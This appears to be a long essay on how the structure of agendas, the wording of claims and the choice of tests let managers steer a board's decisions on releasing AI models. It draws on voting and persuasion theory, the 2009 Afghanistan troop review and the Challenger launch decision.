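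| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited release or delay | Limited release | Limited release or release | Release |
| Delay or release | Delay | Delay or limited release | Limited release |
| Release or limited release | Release | Release or delay | Delay |

The option that enters the vote last always wins. A chair who wants a general release can therefore start by asking whether to limit the release or delay it, which sounds cautious.

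Many disagreements do not produce a cycle. If all three directors saw the options as steps on one scale of caution, and liked each option less the further it was from their favourite, the middle director's favourite would beat every other option, whatever the order of the votes. Carmen does not fit this pattern because she ranks the middle option last. The person who sets the agenda therefore cannot manipulate a board in this way if its members differ only in how cautious they are, but may be able to if they also disagree about who should have access or what rivals will do.

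Directors who look ahead may vote against the option they prefer. When general release enters last, Ben can see that it would beat limited release but lose to delay. He therefore votes for delay in the first vote, although he prefers limited release, and delay wins. A chair who expects this can change the order. If limited release enters last, Carmen can see that it would beat delay. Limited release is her last choice, so she votes for general release in the first vote, and general release wins. The chair can still control the outcome with these directors, but now has to know how they vote as well as what they want.

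A rule that fixes the order of votes helps more. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) points out that British and American parliamentary procedure normally puts the status quo last, so a proposal can win only if a majority prefers it to the status quo. If delay is the status quo here, only limited release can beat it, so the chair cannot get a general release however the earlier votes are ordered.

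### Larger choices

A committee with hundreds of options cannot vote on every pair, so it eliminates them in stages by answering a series of questions. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, Plott and Levine (1978) studied how much the choice of questions affects the outcome. They belonged to a large flying club that was about to choose the size and make-up of its aircraft fleet. Earlier discussions had cut the possibilities from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred. Members held strong, conflicting opinions, and the club would decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda, so they designed one.

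One meeting could not show how much the agenda had contributed to the result, and they later tested the idea with committees in a laboratory. They concluded that, within a range of circumstances, it appears possible to control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, but that nobody yet knew the limits of that range. A follow-up chapter, *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), describes one likely limit. The experiments had severely restricted conversation among committee members, whereas directors can talk to each other before and during a meeting.

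With the three directors, the chair can change the outcome by choosing between two reasonable opening questions. Suppose the chair first asks whether to release the model in some form or to delay it. Alice votes to release and Carmen to delay, which leaves the decision to Ben. If he takes "in some form" to mean the limited release he wants, he votes to release. The chair then asks how wide the release should be, and Alice and Carmen outvote him in favour of general release, his last choice. If the chair had first asked whether to open the model to everyone, Ben and Carmen would have voted no, and Alice and Ben would then have chosen limited release over delay.

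*Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) gives a much more sweeping result for choices with at least two dimensions, such as how long to test a model and how many customers to admit. Such choices almost never have an option that can survive a vote against every other. When none exists, an agenda setter can find a series of majority votes that leads from any starting point to any other, however extreme.

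Suppose Alice wants 2 weeks of extra testing and 4,000 customers at launch, Ben wants 10 weeks and 4,000, and Carmen wants 6 weeks and 10,000. Each prefers the plan closest to their ideal, counting a difference of one week the same as a difference of 1,000 customers. The current plan is near the middle of these three ideals, and the chair proposes three changes, one after another.

| Plan | Distance from Alice's ideal | Distance from Ben's ideal | Distance from Carmen's ideal | Who prefers it to the plan above |
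|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current plan: 6 weeks, 6,000 customers | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 | |
| 6 weeks, 3,000 customers | 4.1 | 4.1 | 7.0 | Alice and Ben |
| No extra weeks, 7,000 customers | 3.6 | 10.4 | 6.7 | Alice and Carmen |
| 11 weeks, 14,000 customers | 13.5 | 10.0 | 6.4 | Ben and Carmen |

Each change wins a majority, yet all three directors like the last plan less than the one they started with.

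McKelvey's conclusion about agenda control depends on strong assumptions. The setter must know every voter's preferences. Voters must treat each vote as if it were the last and switch even for a tiny gain, such as the 0.3 that wins Carmen over in the second vote. The setter must also be free to make as many proposals as necessary, however different from each other. In the 1976 paper, McKelvey also assumed that voters judge options by simple distance, as in the table. That assumption matters less than the others because *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to much more general preferences.

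Feld and colleagues found that it is much easier to move a committee towards the centre of its members' views than away from it. They measured an agenda setter's freedom with the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half of the members' ideal points on either side. The more closely the ideal points balance around one point, the smaller the yolk. When the yolk is small, a setter who wants an extreme result typically needs a series of votes that is impractically long or swings widely between options. The plans in the table already jump from no extra weeks to 11, which most boards would question.

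More recent theory suggests that looking ahead may not protect voters when only one person can make proposals. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a setter who makes a series of proposals, fitting each to whatever the voters have already passed. The voters look ahead and the setter cannot commit to future proposals, yet she gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the initial default. This holds if preferences meet a condition called manipulability, which they do when the range of possible policies is rich enough, as in choices about how to divide money.

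### One proposal, take it or leave it

Managers can usually bring the board a single proposal to accept or refuse, without needing a series of votes. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models this for local referendums on public spending. An official who wants the largest possible budget proposes an amount, and the voters approve or reject it. If they reject it, spending is set by law, for example at zero or at the previous year's budget. The official knows what the voters want, and nobody else can make a proposal, so the voters cannot hold out for the amount they like best.

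The same reasoning applies to a board deciding how many weeks of extra testing to do before a release. The board's ideal is 8 weeks and management's is 2. Let q be the number of weeks of testing that will follow if the board rejects management's proposal. The board accepts any proposal at least as close to 8 as q is, so management proposes the acceptable number closest to 2. If q is at most 2 or at least 14, management gets 2 weeks. Otherwise, the outcome is 8 minus the distance between q and 8.

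| Default if the board refuses (q) | Distance from the board's ideal | Proposals the board would accept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 weeks | 8 | 0 to 16 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 5 weeks | 3 | 5 to 11 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 8 weeks | 0 | 8 weeks only | 8 weeks |
| 10 weeks | 2 | 6 to 10 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 20 weeks | 12 | 0 to 20 weeks | 2 weeks |

Management does equally well whether the default after a refusal is no extra testing or 20 weeks of it. The board thinks 2 weeks is far too short, but it accepts 2 because 20 is even further from what it wants. Raising the default from 8 weeks to 10 cuts the testing that takes place from 8 weeks to 6, even though it looks like a stricter rule. These effects are separate from any psychological attachment to the status quo, because the board in the model compares only outcomes.

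Romer and Rosenthal gave the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more voters will pay to replace it, and the larger the new bridge the department can get them to approve. They also discussed bills then before Congress that would have required agencies to justify federal programmes' budgets from zero at least every five years. Supporters hoped the bills would cut waste, but Romer and Rosenthal warned that they could strengthen agencies whose work Congress would never allow to stop, because rejecting an agency's proposal would leave it with no funding.

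Oregon school districts had to ask voters to approve any budget above a legal limit, which grew by 6% a year from a base tied to the district's spending in 1916. Where that base was small, rejecting the budget could leave the schools with almost nothing. Between 1987 and 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed districts at least the previous year's spending in dollars if voters rejected the budget. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this change sharply limited districts' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the consequences of rejection. The evidence concerns schools and voters rather than boards, but it supports the central claim that a proposer gains power when refusal would be painful.

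The 20-week result depends on how much the board dislikes waiting. The table weights a week too many the same as a week too few. If the board minded each missing week of testing three times as much as each surplus week, the 20-week default would produce 4 weeks of testing instead of 2. A board that could tolerate an indefinite delay could safely refuse the proposal.

This matters for OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, whose silence may either allow a release or block it. If the committee found an indefinite block unacceptable, both defaults would be far from what it wanted, and management could use either one to win approval for a weak proposal. The company's directors have a duty to set stockholders' interests aside on safety, which should make a long delay easier to accept and a threat to refuse more believable. They might still worry about keeping a useful defensive tool from the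 public.

### Keeping a matter off the agenda

Managers who prefer the default to anything the board would accept do best to propose nothing. If a model will be released on management's chosen date unless the board objects, raising the matter can only delay the release. In the early 1960s, the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that their colleagues studied who won open disputes but overlooked what they called the second face of power, the use of accepted values, institutions and procedures to keep disputes from arising by limiting decisions to "safe" issues.

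In an AI company, procedure is probably the most important of these means. If only major releases go to the board, someone has to decide which releases are major. An update to an existing model, or a new tool that lets the model act on the internet, may increase the danger without counting as a release. Even directors who read every paper carefully will miss such a decision if nobody writes a paper about it. OpenAI's statement that its safety determinations "may be" reviewed leaves room for someone to choose which ones are, and some of its past releases bypassed internal review.

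The idea is hard to test because researchers cannot easily observe decisions that nobody made. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that Bachrach and Baratz had failed to distinguish deliberate, covert control from a more general bias in how institutions work. The distinction matters in a company too. A board may be unaware of a risky launch because a manager hid it or because the rules never required anyone to mention it, and only the first involves misconduct. A director can look for unreviewed launches by comparing the products a company has released with the reviews the board has seen, but safer options that nobody proposed leave much less evidence.

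### The 2009 review of troops for Afghanistan

There is rarely public evidence of the options a company board saw, but there is for President Barack Obama's decision in autumn 2009 on whether to send more American troops to Afghanistan. Woodward (2010) reported in *Military thwarted president seeking choice in Afghanistan* that Obama spent two months asking his military advisers for a range of options and felt that they were steering him towards one. His three most senior military advisers all wanted 40,000 more troops. At the eighth review meeting, on 11 November, he complained that they had given him one option after agreeing to discuss three.

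The list was longer than that on paper. A reader's comment on Small Wars Journal (2010) summarised the published account as four options. Two would have added 40,000 troops and kept them there until 2016, and everyone involved apparently considered the other two infeasible. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, reported that the Pentagon had also presented a "low risk option" of 80,000 extra troops, which makes 40,000 look like a compromise. A review of *Obama's Wars*, Woodward's book on the episode, in the military journal Strategic Studies Quarterly noted that the president's two military alternatives really differed only in the number of additional troops.

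Publicity also made refusal look worse. In September someone had leaked an assessment by General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, and Woodward wrote the front-page story. *Bob Woodward Meet... Bob Woodward* (Common Dreams, 2010) gives the headline as "McChrystal: More Forces or 'Mission Failure'". The article is an opinion piece hostile to the war, but its main point closely fits Romer and Rosenthal's model. A proposer can ask for more if the public believes that the default is failure.

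Obama eventually wrote an option himself, dictating a six-page "terms sheet" that sought to limit American involvement, according to the news report *Bob Woodward book details Obama battles with advisers over exit plan for Afghan war* (2010). In the end, he decided to add 30,000 troops and begin withdrawals in July 2011, according to *Obama's War* (Sapolsky, 2010).

People disagree about who won. The Christian Science Monitor's review of the book said the president had reasserted civilian control of the military. A less flattering reading is that he accepted three-quarters of the request and added a deadline. On either reading, the advisers' list could have influenced the decision without determining it. Nobody can know how many troops he would have sent if the first list had included a serious plan for a smaller mission.

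Woodward's account also has a slant, because it relies heavily on interviews with participants, including one with Obama in July 2010, and people who describe a controversial decision afterwards have reasons to present their part in it well. The officers' defenders argued that the officers had offered the only course they believed would work. That is a fair answer to a charge of bad faith, but an adviser who thinks the alternatives will fail can still explain what each would require and why it would fail, so that the person deciding can judge.

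### How much of this applies to a board?

In the models, the agenda setter has unusually complete control. Rosenthal (2012) wrote in *The Setter Model* that his and Romer's model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". Boards can loosen that structure in several ways.

The right to amend a proposal removes most of the setter's advantage. If the board in the testing example can change 2 weeks to 8, it gets 8 whatever the default is. If the directors disagree only about the number of weeks, the middle director's choice wins. In the example with customers and weeks, any director could propose returning to the original plan, and all three would prefer it to the one they ended up with. But the right to amend helps only if directors can draft a workable amendment. A director can easily replace "2 weeks" with "8 weeks", but would need technical help to design a trial with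 vetted customers.

Many boards settle matters by discussion and vote only to record what they have agreed. The order of votes then matters much less, and the results about voting cycles apply only loosely. Romer and Rosenthal's model still fits, because a chief executive can bring a single recommendation to a discussion as easily as to a vote, and directors who say nothing in effect accept it.

Boards also deal with the same managers repeatedly, so a board can gain by refusing a proposal that it should accept if the choice came up only once. Suppose the board's ideal is 8 weeks, the default is 20, and management always proposes 2. Accepting leaves the board 6 weeks from its ideal at every release, while refusing once leaves it 12 weeks away at that release. If management then learns to propose 8, the board's total distance from its ideal is the same after two releases as if it had accepted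 both times, and smaller from the third release on. The board will refuse for this reason only if it believes management will learn, and directors whose terms are about to end may be unwilling to wait for the benefit.

Dealing with the same people repeatedly can also help the person who sets the agenda. Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* reports a laboratory experiment in which committees voted on a series of proposals. Some chairs controlled the order of the votes and used it to their own advantage. Members did little to punish them, because chairs returned other people's support more often than ordinary members did. A chief executive who helps directors on other matters may likewise meet less resistance than slanted board papers deserve. But repeated dealings can also reduce trust. A review of *Obama's Wars* on the journalist Peter Bergen's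 website describes how troop requests that shifted from 13,000 to 30,000 earlier in 2009 had already made the White House suspect a trick.

Finally, a board can refuse a proposal and ask for another. If the directors expect the revised proposal to be 7 weeks, they expect refusal to lead to 7 weeks instead of the default of 20, so management can no longer get them to accept 2. But the same managers usually write the revision. Obama, as commander-in-chief, spent two months asking for new options and in the end had to draft his own. A committee of part-time directors without its own staff would find it much harder to write an alternative if its request failed.

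## What can a board learn from managers who want to release?

Directors usually know that the managers advising them want the release to go ahead. They can discount what they hear, ask for proof or insist on a test, and economists have worked out how much each can achieve when the adviser has a stake in the decision. The economists' models mostly assume that the decision-maker reasons perfectly, so in these models any failure to learn comes from the adviser's interests, not from how the advice is worded.

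### Claims the board cannot check

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows something the decision-maker does not and can say anything without penalty. An assurance that "the team is comfortable with the safeguards" is a claim of this kind. The decision-maker cannot verify it, but she knows how far the adviser's aims differ from her own. Crawford and Sobel found that the adviser can credibly convey only a range in which the truth lies, and can convey more information when their aims are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in one of the proofs but confirmed the theorem.

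Suppose a model needs between 0 and 12 weeks of extra testing, with every number equally likely, and only the managers know the right one. The managers always want two weeks less than the board would. If they named an exact number, the board would add two weeks. The managers would expect this and name a lower number, and soon the board would learn nothing from the numbers.

A vaguer message can still be credible. If the managers say "less than 10 weeks", the board orders 5, the middle of that range. If they say "more than 10", it orders 11. When the right number of weeks is 9, the managers want 7, which is closer to 5 than to 11, so they truthfully say "less than 10". When it is 11, they want 9, which is closer to 11 than to 5, so they truthfully say "more than 10".

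| How much less testing the managers want | Most they can credibly convey | Testing the board orders |
|---|---|---|
| No less | The exact number | The exact number |
| Half a week | 0 to 6 weeks, 6 to 10, or 10 to 12 | 3, 8 or 11 weeks |
| 2 weeks | 0 to 10 weeks, or 10 to 12 | 5 or 11 weeks |
| 3 weeks or more | Nothing | 6 weeks |

The ranges are narrowest where the news is worst for the managers, so a board can learn much more when managers admit that a model needs a lot more work than when they claim it needs little. The table shows the best case for the board. If directors expect the managers' statements to be uninformative, the managers have no reason to choose them carefully, and the board learns nothing even when the two sides nearly agree.

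### Claims the board can check

When directors can verify what managers tell them, managers who want to mislead them have to stay silent rather than lie. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed why silence may not help either. He imagined a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. The seller may label a box vaguely or not at all, but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples later. A buyer who reads "at least six apples" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". By the same logic, the buyer should conclude that a box with no label is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number.

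Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same conclusion about a salesman with several pieces of data. By this argument, directors considering a release should treat any missing safety result as a bad one. Managers with a mediocre result would then disclose it to keep the board from assuming something worse. Economists call this process unravelling.

The argument holds only if directors can verify at no cost whatever the managers disclose, actually assume the worst about the rest, and know that there is something to disclose. Milgrom acknowledges that in his version the buyer can, in effect, verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know".

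*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* examines what happens when the listener does not know how much the speaker knows, and finds that unravelling can stop. Suppose there is an even chance that a model is unsafe, and an even chance that outside experts have finished a study that would reveal whether it is. Managers disclose a good result and hide a bad one, so they are hiding a bad result in a quarter of cases and have nothing to report in half. A board that hears nothing should raise its estimate that the model is unsafe from 50% to 67%, but not to 100%, because some silent managers really have no result. A director can make a bad result harder to hide by asking whether the study has finished, because managers who have one must then disclose it, refuse to answer or lie.

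Board papers also have to be short. Milgrom found that when a buyer can take in only some of the data, the salesman reports the most favourable items. The buyer should then assume that everything left out is no better than the worst item reported. If a board paper describes four of 30 tests, directors should assume that the other 26 went no better than the weakest of the four.

### Choosing the test

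Managers who cannot lie or hide results may still be able to choose the test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who must report the full outcome of an investigation to a judge, but decides which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witnesses. 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor can raise this to 60% with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation but still convicts, because half of the defendants it incriminates are guilty, which meets her standard.

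A board can be in the judge's position. Suppose there is a 0.4 chance that a model is adequately safe, and the board approves a release if it thinks the chance is at least 0.8. The managers want approval whether or not the model is adequate. They choose a test that passes every adequate model and a share x of the inadequate ones.

The chance that a model passes is 0.4 + 0.6x, so the chance that a model which passed is adequate is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6x). The board approves if this is at least 0.8, which means that 0.4 must be at least 0.32 + 0.48x. The largest value of x that satisfies this is 0.08 / 0.48, or one in six. For 300 such models, of which 120 are adequate and 180 are not, the managers' choices look like this:

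| Test | Inadequate models that pass | Chance that a model which passed is adequate | Models the board approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | | 40% | None |
| Perfect test | 0 | 100% | 120 (40%) |
| Passes one in six inadequate models | 30 | 80% | 150 (50%) |
| Passes one in three inadequate models | 60 | 67% | None |

The managers prefer the test that passes one in six of the models below the bar. With this test, they get approval half the time, and one in five of the approved models is below the bar, even though nobody has falsified a result.

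The board does no better with this test than if it had refused all 300 models untested. A bar of 0.8 means that directors consider approving an inadequate model four times as bad as refusing an adequate one, so the 30 bad approvals cancel the benefit of the 120 good ones. A perfect test would have given the board the full benefit of those 120.

Directors can get a better test by setting a higher bar for approval. If they required a 90% probability that a model is adequate, the test that best served the managers would pass only about one in 14 inadequate models, and approvals would fall from 50% to 44%. But this works only if the managers believe the board would refuse a model it thought 80% likely to be adequate, even though 80% is just enough to justify approval by the board's own values.

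Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the board knows which test the managers chose and how often it errs, and that when the managers choose the test, they know no more about the model than the board does. They also assume that managers cannot conceal the result, but Kamenica (2019) notes that the outcome is the same if managers publicly choose how much to find out and then decide which verifiable results to reveal. A board that knows which test the managers ran can treat silence as a sign that the model failed.

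A board with several members can do worse than a single judge. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) describes three voters and three equally likely situations. In each situation, a proposal gives one voter a gain of 1.1 and the other two a loss of 1 each. Without more information, all three voters would reject the proposal. With full information, two would still reject it. But a politician who wants it passed can commission a test that identifies one voter who will lose and reveals nothing else. Each of the other two then has an even chance of gaining, worth 0.05 on average, so they approve. The proposal passes every time, although each voter loses 0.3 on average.

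Directors who want different things from a release could be open to the same tactic, but they could prevent it by requiring a unanimous vote. Alonso and Câmara found that voters each prefer unanimity to any other voting rule if they agree about what makes a proposal better or worse and would all make the same decision if they knew the facts. A unanimity rule may block some good proposals, but it can force the politician seeking approval to design a more informative test.

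### How many tests, and how hard did the testers try?

Managers often choose which tests to run and which results to report. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) models a firm that commissions studies, sees the findings and shows a regulator any subset of them. Money, time and the supply of experts limit what the firm can study, and these limits vary between projects. A regulator who receives two studies may struggle to tell whether the firm could run only two or ran more and left some out.

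Suppose managers need only one favourable result to release a model, and five independent tests each have a 0.3 chance of wrongly clearing an unsafe one. The chance that all five tests catch an unsafe model is 0.7^5, or about 0.17, so the managers have about a 0.83 chance of getting the result they need.

The table keeps the 0.4 starting chance that the model is adequate, and assumes that adequate models always pass.

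| What the board reads | What happened | Chance of this report if the model is unsafe | Chance that the model is adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Passed an independent test" | One test, one pass | 30% | 69% |
| "Passed an independent test" | Five tests, managers reported one pass | 83% | 44% |
| "Passed two independent tests" | Two tests, two passes | 9% | 88% |
| "Passed two independent tests" | Five tests, managers reported two passes | 47% | 59% |
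| "Passed all five tests" | Five tests, five passes | 0.2% | 99.6% |

A board with a bar of 0.8 would approve after two passes if it believed the company had run only two tests. If the two passes came from five tests, it should refuse. The report's wording would be accurate in both cases, so directors have to ask how many tests the company ran, including any it started and abandoned. They should also ask whether it kept testing until the model passed, since an unsafe model would need only three or four attempts on average to pass a test.

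The figures depend on the tests being independent. If all five used the same prompts and the same testers, they might all miss the same danger, and five passes could be little better evidence of safety than one.

The testers' effort matters for a similar reason. Tests for dangerous abilities usually work by trying to make the model show them, so a negative result may mean that the ability is absent or that the testers gave up too soon. Suppose testers would find the ability in 20% of dangerous models after a day and in 90% after a month. They could truthfully report that they "found no dangerous capability" after either period, but with the same starting chance of 40%, a negative result after a day raises the chance that the model is safe to only 45%, while one after a month raises it to 87%.

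Managers could get a test that passes one in six dangerous models, without designing anything that looks weak, by ending the testing as soon as testers have had enough time to catch the other five. To judge a negative result, the board needs to know how long testers had, what tools they used, whether they could turn off the model's refusals, and how often the same methods found abilities that the testers already knew were there.

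### Formal and real authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished in 1997 between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior who knows less than a subordinate will often approve the subordinate's proposal because she has no better idea and expects it to be better than nothing. She keeps the right to refuse but seldom has a reason to use it.

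Suppose a board has a 10% chance of learning enough by itself to judge a release, and the managers have a 90% chance. If the board accepts the managers' proposals whenever only the managers know enough, the managers control 81% of decisions and the board controls 10%. In the remaining 9%, neither group knows enough. A stronger veto for the board would not change these figures, but a staff of its own or independent reviews might.

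Aghion and Tirole also identified a drawback of closer supervision. If the superior often overrules the subordinate, the subordinate has less reason to investigate. At an AI company, managers who expected the board to redo their analysis might put less work into it.

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) describes a related problem. Boards both advise and monitor chief executives. A chief executive who shares information gets better advice, but the board can also use it to monitor him more closely. He may be reluctant to confide in an independent board because it is a tougher monitor. The paper concludes that a board friendly to management can sometimes be the best choice.

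If a committee's main job is to check management and it gives managers little useful advice, they may have little reason to bring it doubts that they do not have to report. The problem is worst for early concerns, such as an engineer's suspicion that a safeguard is fragile, because the committee may not know enough to ask about them. It is milder for test results that the committee has a right to demand.

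The argument for friendly boards is also weaker for safety decisions than for ordinary business decisions. A friendly board that hears about a danger and does nothing gains little from being told. When outsiders would bear most of the harm, the board's willingness to refuse matters more to them than the quality of its advice to the chief executive.

In the theory of test choice, by contrast, a stricter board gets a more informative test. The two theories are compatible because they describe managers in different situations. Managers who need the board's approval have to produce better evidence when the board is stricter, while managers who can go ahead without approval can respond by telling the board less. A board that wants to be strict therefore has good reason to make sure its approval is required.

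### Laboratory tests

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) tested versions of all three theories with one game. In the main experiment, as described in a 2019 working-paper version, 384 New York University students played as senders or receivers. In each round, the computer drew a ball from an urn with two blue balls and one red. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour correctly, while the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red.

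The sender first announced a rule for which message to send for each colour of ball, such as reporting every red ball and half the blue balls as red. The rule then determined the message with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the group. Otherwise, the sender saw the ball and could choose again. In some groups, senders could send any message. In others, they could only report the true colour or send a neutral message that revealed nothing by itself.

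When the rule applies only 20% of the time, theory predicts the same outcomes as if senders could not bind themselves, so those groups test the theories about claims that nobody can check and claims that anyone can check. When the rule always applies, choosing it is like choosing a test. The researchers scored how much a perfectly rational receiver could learn from the sender's behaviour, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

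| | Rule applies 20% of the time | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender can lie: predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sender can lie: observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Sender can only withhold: predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Sender can only withhold: observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

The general pattern matches the theory. Binding senders to a rule made them more informative when they could lie and less informative when they could only withhold. The largest departure is in the last column, where senders who could not lie revealed far more than those who could, although the theory predicts the same score for both groups. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this to "commitment blindness", meaning that some senders ignored their power to commit to a rule. These senders reported every ball as red when they could lie, which told the receiver nothing, and revealed nearly everything when they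 could not. This gives a board reason to insist on claims it can verify, even when the company has agreed to a testing plan in advance.

Receivers differed more from the theory's perfect reasoner. According to a supplement to the published paper, some required too much evidence before guessing red, some too little, and about a quarter came within five percentage points of the correct standard. The label on a message also influenced them beyond the evidence the message carried. In a simplified version of the game, when the evidence made red at least as likely as blue, receivers guessed red 62% of the time if the message was "red" and 38% if it was "blue". Directors may likewise give the word "passed" more weight than the underlying test justifies.

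Real receivers do not all approve at the same point, so a sender who gives them only just enough evidence risks rejection. The best strategy with the receivers in this experiment was to reveal somewhat more than the theory recommends, but not everything. Managers who are unsure exactly how much evidence the board requires have a similar reason to choose a better test than the one that passes one in six.

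The supplement also reports a version with a stricter receiver, whose bar was three-quarters instead of a half. Senders revealed more in this version. Their score on a different measure of information rose from 0.30 to 0.42, still below the theoretical prediction of 0.63. Raising the bar therefore helped but did not guarantee a good test.

Earlier experiments, which Fréchette and colleagues review, found that receivers are too trusting of claims they cannot check and not suspicious enough of silence. Senders respond to the lack of suspicion by disclosing less. Unravelling has also failed outside the laboratory, for nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades. This is probably the most worrying evidence for boards, because the argument that silence is harmless depends on directors being more suspicious than people usually are.

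All the participants in the main experiment were students. They earned about $37 on average and played with a different partner each round. Directors deal with the same managers repeatedly, but they read evidence much more complicated than the colour of a ball, and the managers usually understand it better than the directors do.

### When managers share the board's aims

Managers may not want to release an unsafe model. They could lose their jobs, reputations and shares in the company, and many joined because they were worried about the risks of AI. If so, the conflict that the theories describe may hardly exist.

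This objection is strong. In Crawford and Sobel's theory, managers with exactly the same aims as the board can tell it everything they know. In the test example, the managers choose a weak test only because they benefit from releasing an inadequate model. If such a release harmed them at all, and testing were free, they would choose the perfect test.

But because testing takes time, a smaller difference in aims can matter. Suppose the managers could spend an extra $50 million to replace the test that passes one in six inadequate models with a perfect one, which would prevent a bad release in 10% of cases. If a bad release costs the company $200 million, the better test saves the company an average of $20 million, less than the test costs. If the release also costs outsiders $800 million, the average saving to the company and outsiders combined is $100 million, and the test is worth buying.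 Managers who count only the company's losses will therefore stop testing too soon, even if they sincerely want to avoid a bad release.

Managers can also share the board's aims and disagree about the facts. A manager who has spent a year making a model safe may believe it has a 90% chance of meeting the bar when the directors would say 40%. The manager will then see further tests as a waste of time and may leave out a bad result because it seems an obvious fluke. The board would receive much the same paper from a manager who cared only about the launch, so it still needs to ask how many tests there were, even if it trusts the manager's motives.

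Checking everything also has drawbacks. Henry and Ottaviani (2019) studied a biased party that gathers evidence to win approval, such as a company division that wants headquarters to launch its product. They found that when gathering evidence is expensive enough, letting that party decide gives the best overall result. This supports letting managers decide on small, easily reversed releases. It is a weaker argument for letting them decide on releases that could cause severe harm, unless the calculation includes harm to outsiders.

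Directors can keep a record of what managers have told them, even though they cannot observe managers' motives. A manager who has brought the board bad results, or recommended a delay that hurt the company, has given it some reason to believe the next favourable report. If a manager's reports have always favoured release, the models may all have been safe, but the board can find out only by checking some of those reports itself.

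## What happens to safety warnings when a launch date is near?

A fixed launch date leaves less time to check a late warning and makes acting on it more expensive. Outsiders seldom learn how organisations handle such warnings, but after two space shuttle accidents, official investigators questioned many of the people involved and published their findings. In both cases, engineers had worried about the danger that later killed the crew, while the most senior managers either did not hear of it or heard that others had settled the matter. The evidence from AI companies is thinner and concerns less serious harm, though the best-documented case has several of the same features.

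### The Challenger teleconference

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Each booster was a stack of segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. The engineers feared that cold, stiff rubber would not seal the joints quickly enough after ignition.

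Thiokol's engineers learned of the cold forecast at about 2:30 p.m. and had roughly six hours to prepare their case. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, Thiokol suggested in a first call at 5:45 p.m. that the launch wait until at least noon the next day. Judson Lovingood, a NASA manager on the call, thought Thiokol was recommending a delay, while his superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought it was raising questions for the right people to look into.

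The main call began at 8:45 p.m., about 13 hours before the planned launch. The engineers presented about 14 charts, a few of them handwritten. Engineer Roger Boisjoly described the coldest previous launch, in January 1985, when the O-rings were at an estimated 53°F. Hot gas had blown past the first ring and left grease "black just like coal". Someone asked him to quantify his concern, and he could not. Someone else pointed out that gas had also blown past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended that NASA not launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

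Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, disliked this advice. George Hardy said that he was appalled by it but that he would not launch against the contractor's recommendation. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, argued that the second ring would seal if the first was slow. He also objected to creating a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. He acknowledged that he may have complained that the rule could ground the shuttle until April.

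Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about 30. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch, using photographs and a sketch of the joint, until they saw that they were not persuading the managers. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, said it was time for a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision among themselves. They reasoned that a ring could lose three times as much material as in the worst previous case and still seal, and that the second ring would serve as a backup if it did not.

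At about 11 p.m., Thiokol told NASA that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and that it now recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody on the line spoke. The next morning a joint in the right-hand booster failed, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

### Proving that a launch is unsafe

Thiokol started the evening with something close to a veto, since Hardy had said he would not launch over its objection. Explaining to the Commission how the company came to give that up, Lund said Thiokol had always had to defend its claim that a booster was ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He realised only days later that the roles had switched. Boisjoly described the same change at the time of the call, as he saw it.

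Moving the burden of proof can reverse a decision without changing any evidence. The data could not show whether the seals would hold at 26°F. Those inconclusive data would delay the launch if launching required proof of safety, but not if delaying required proof of danger.

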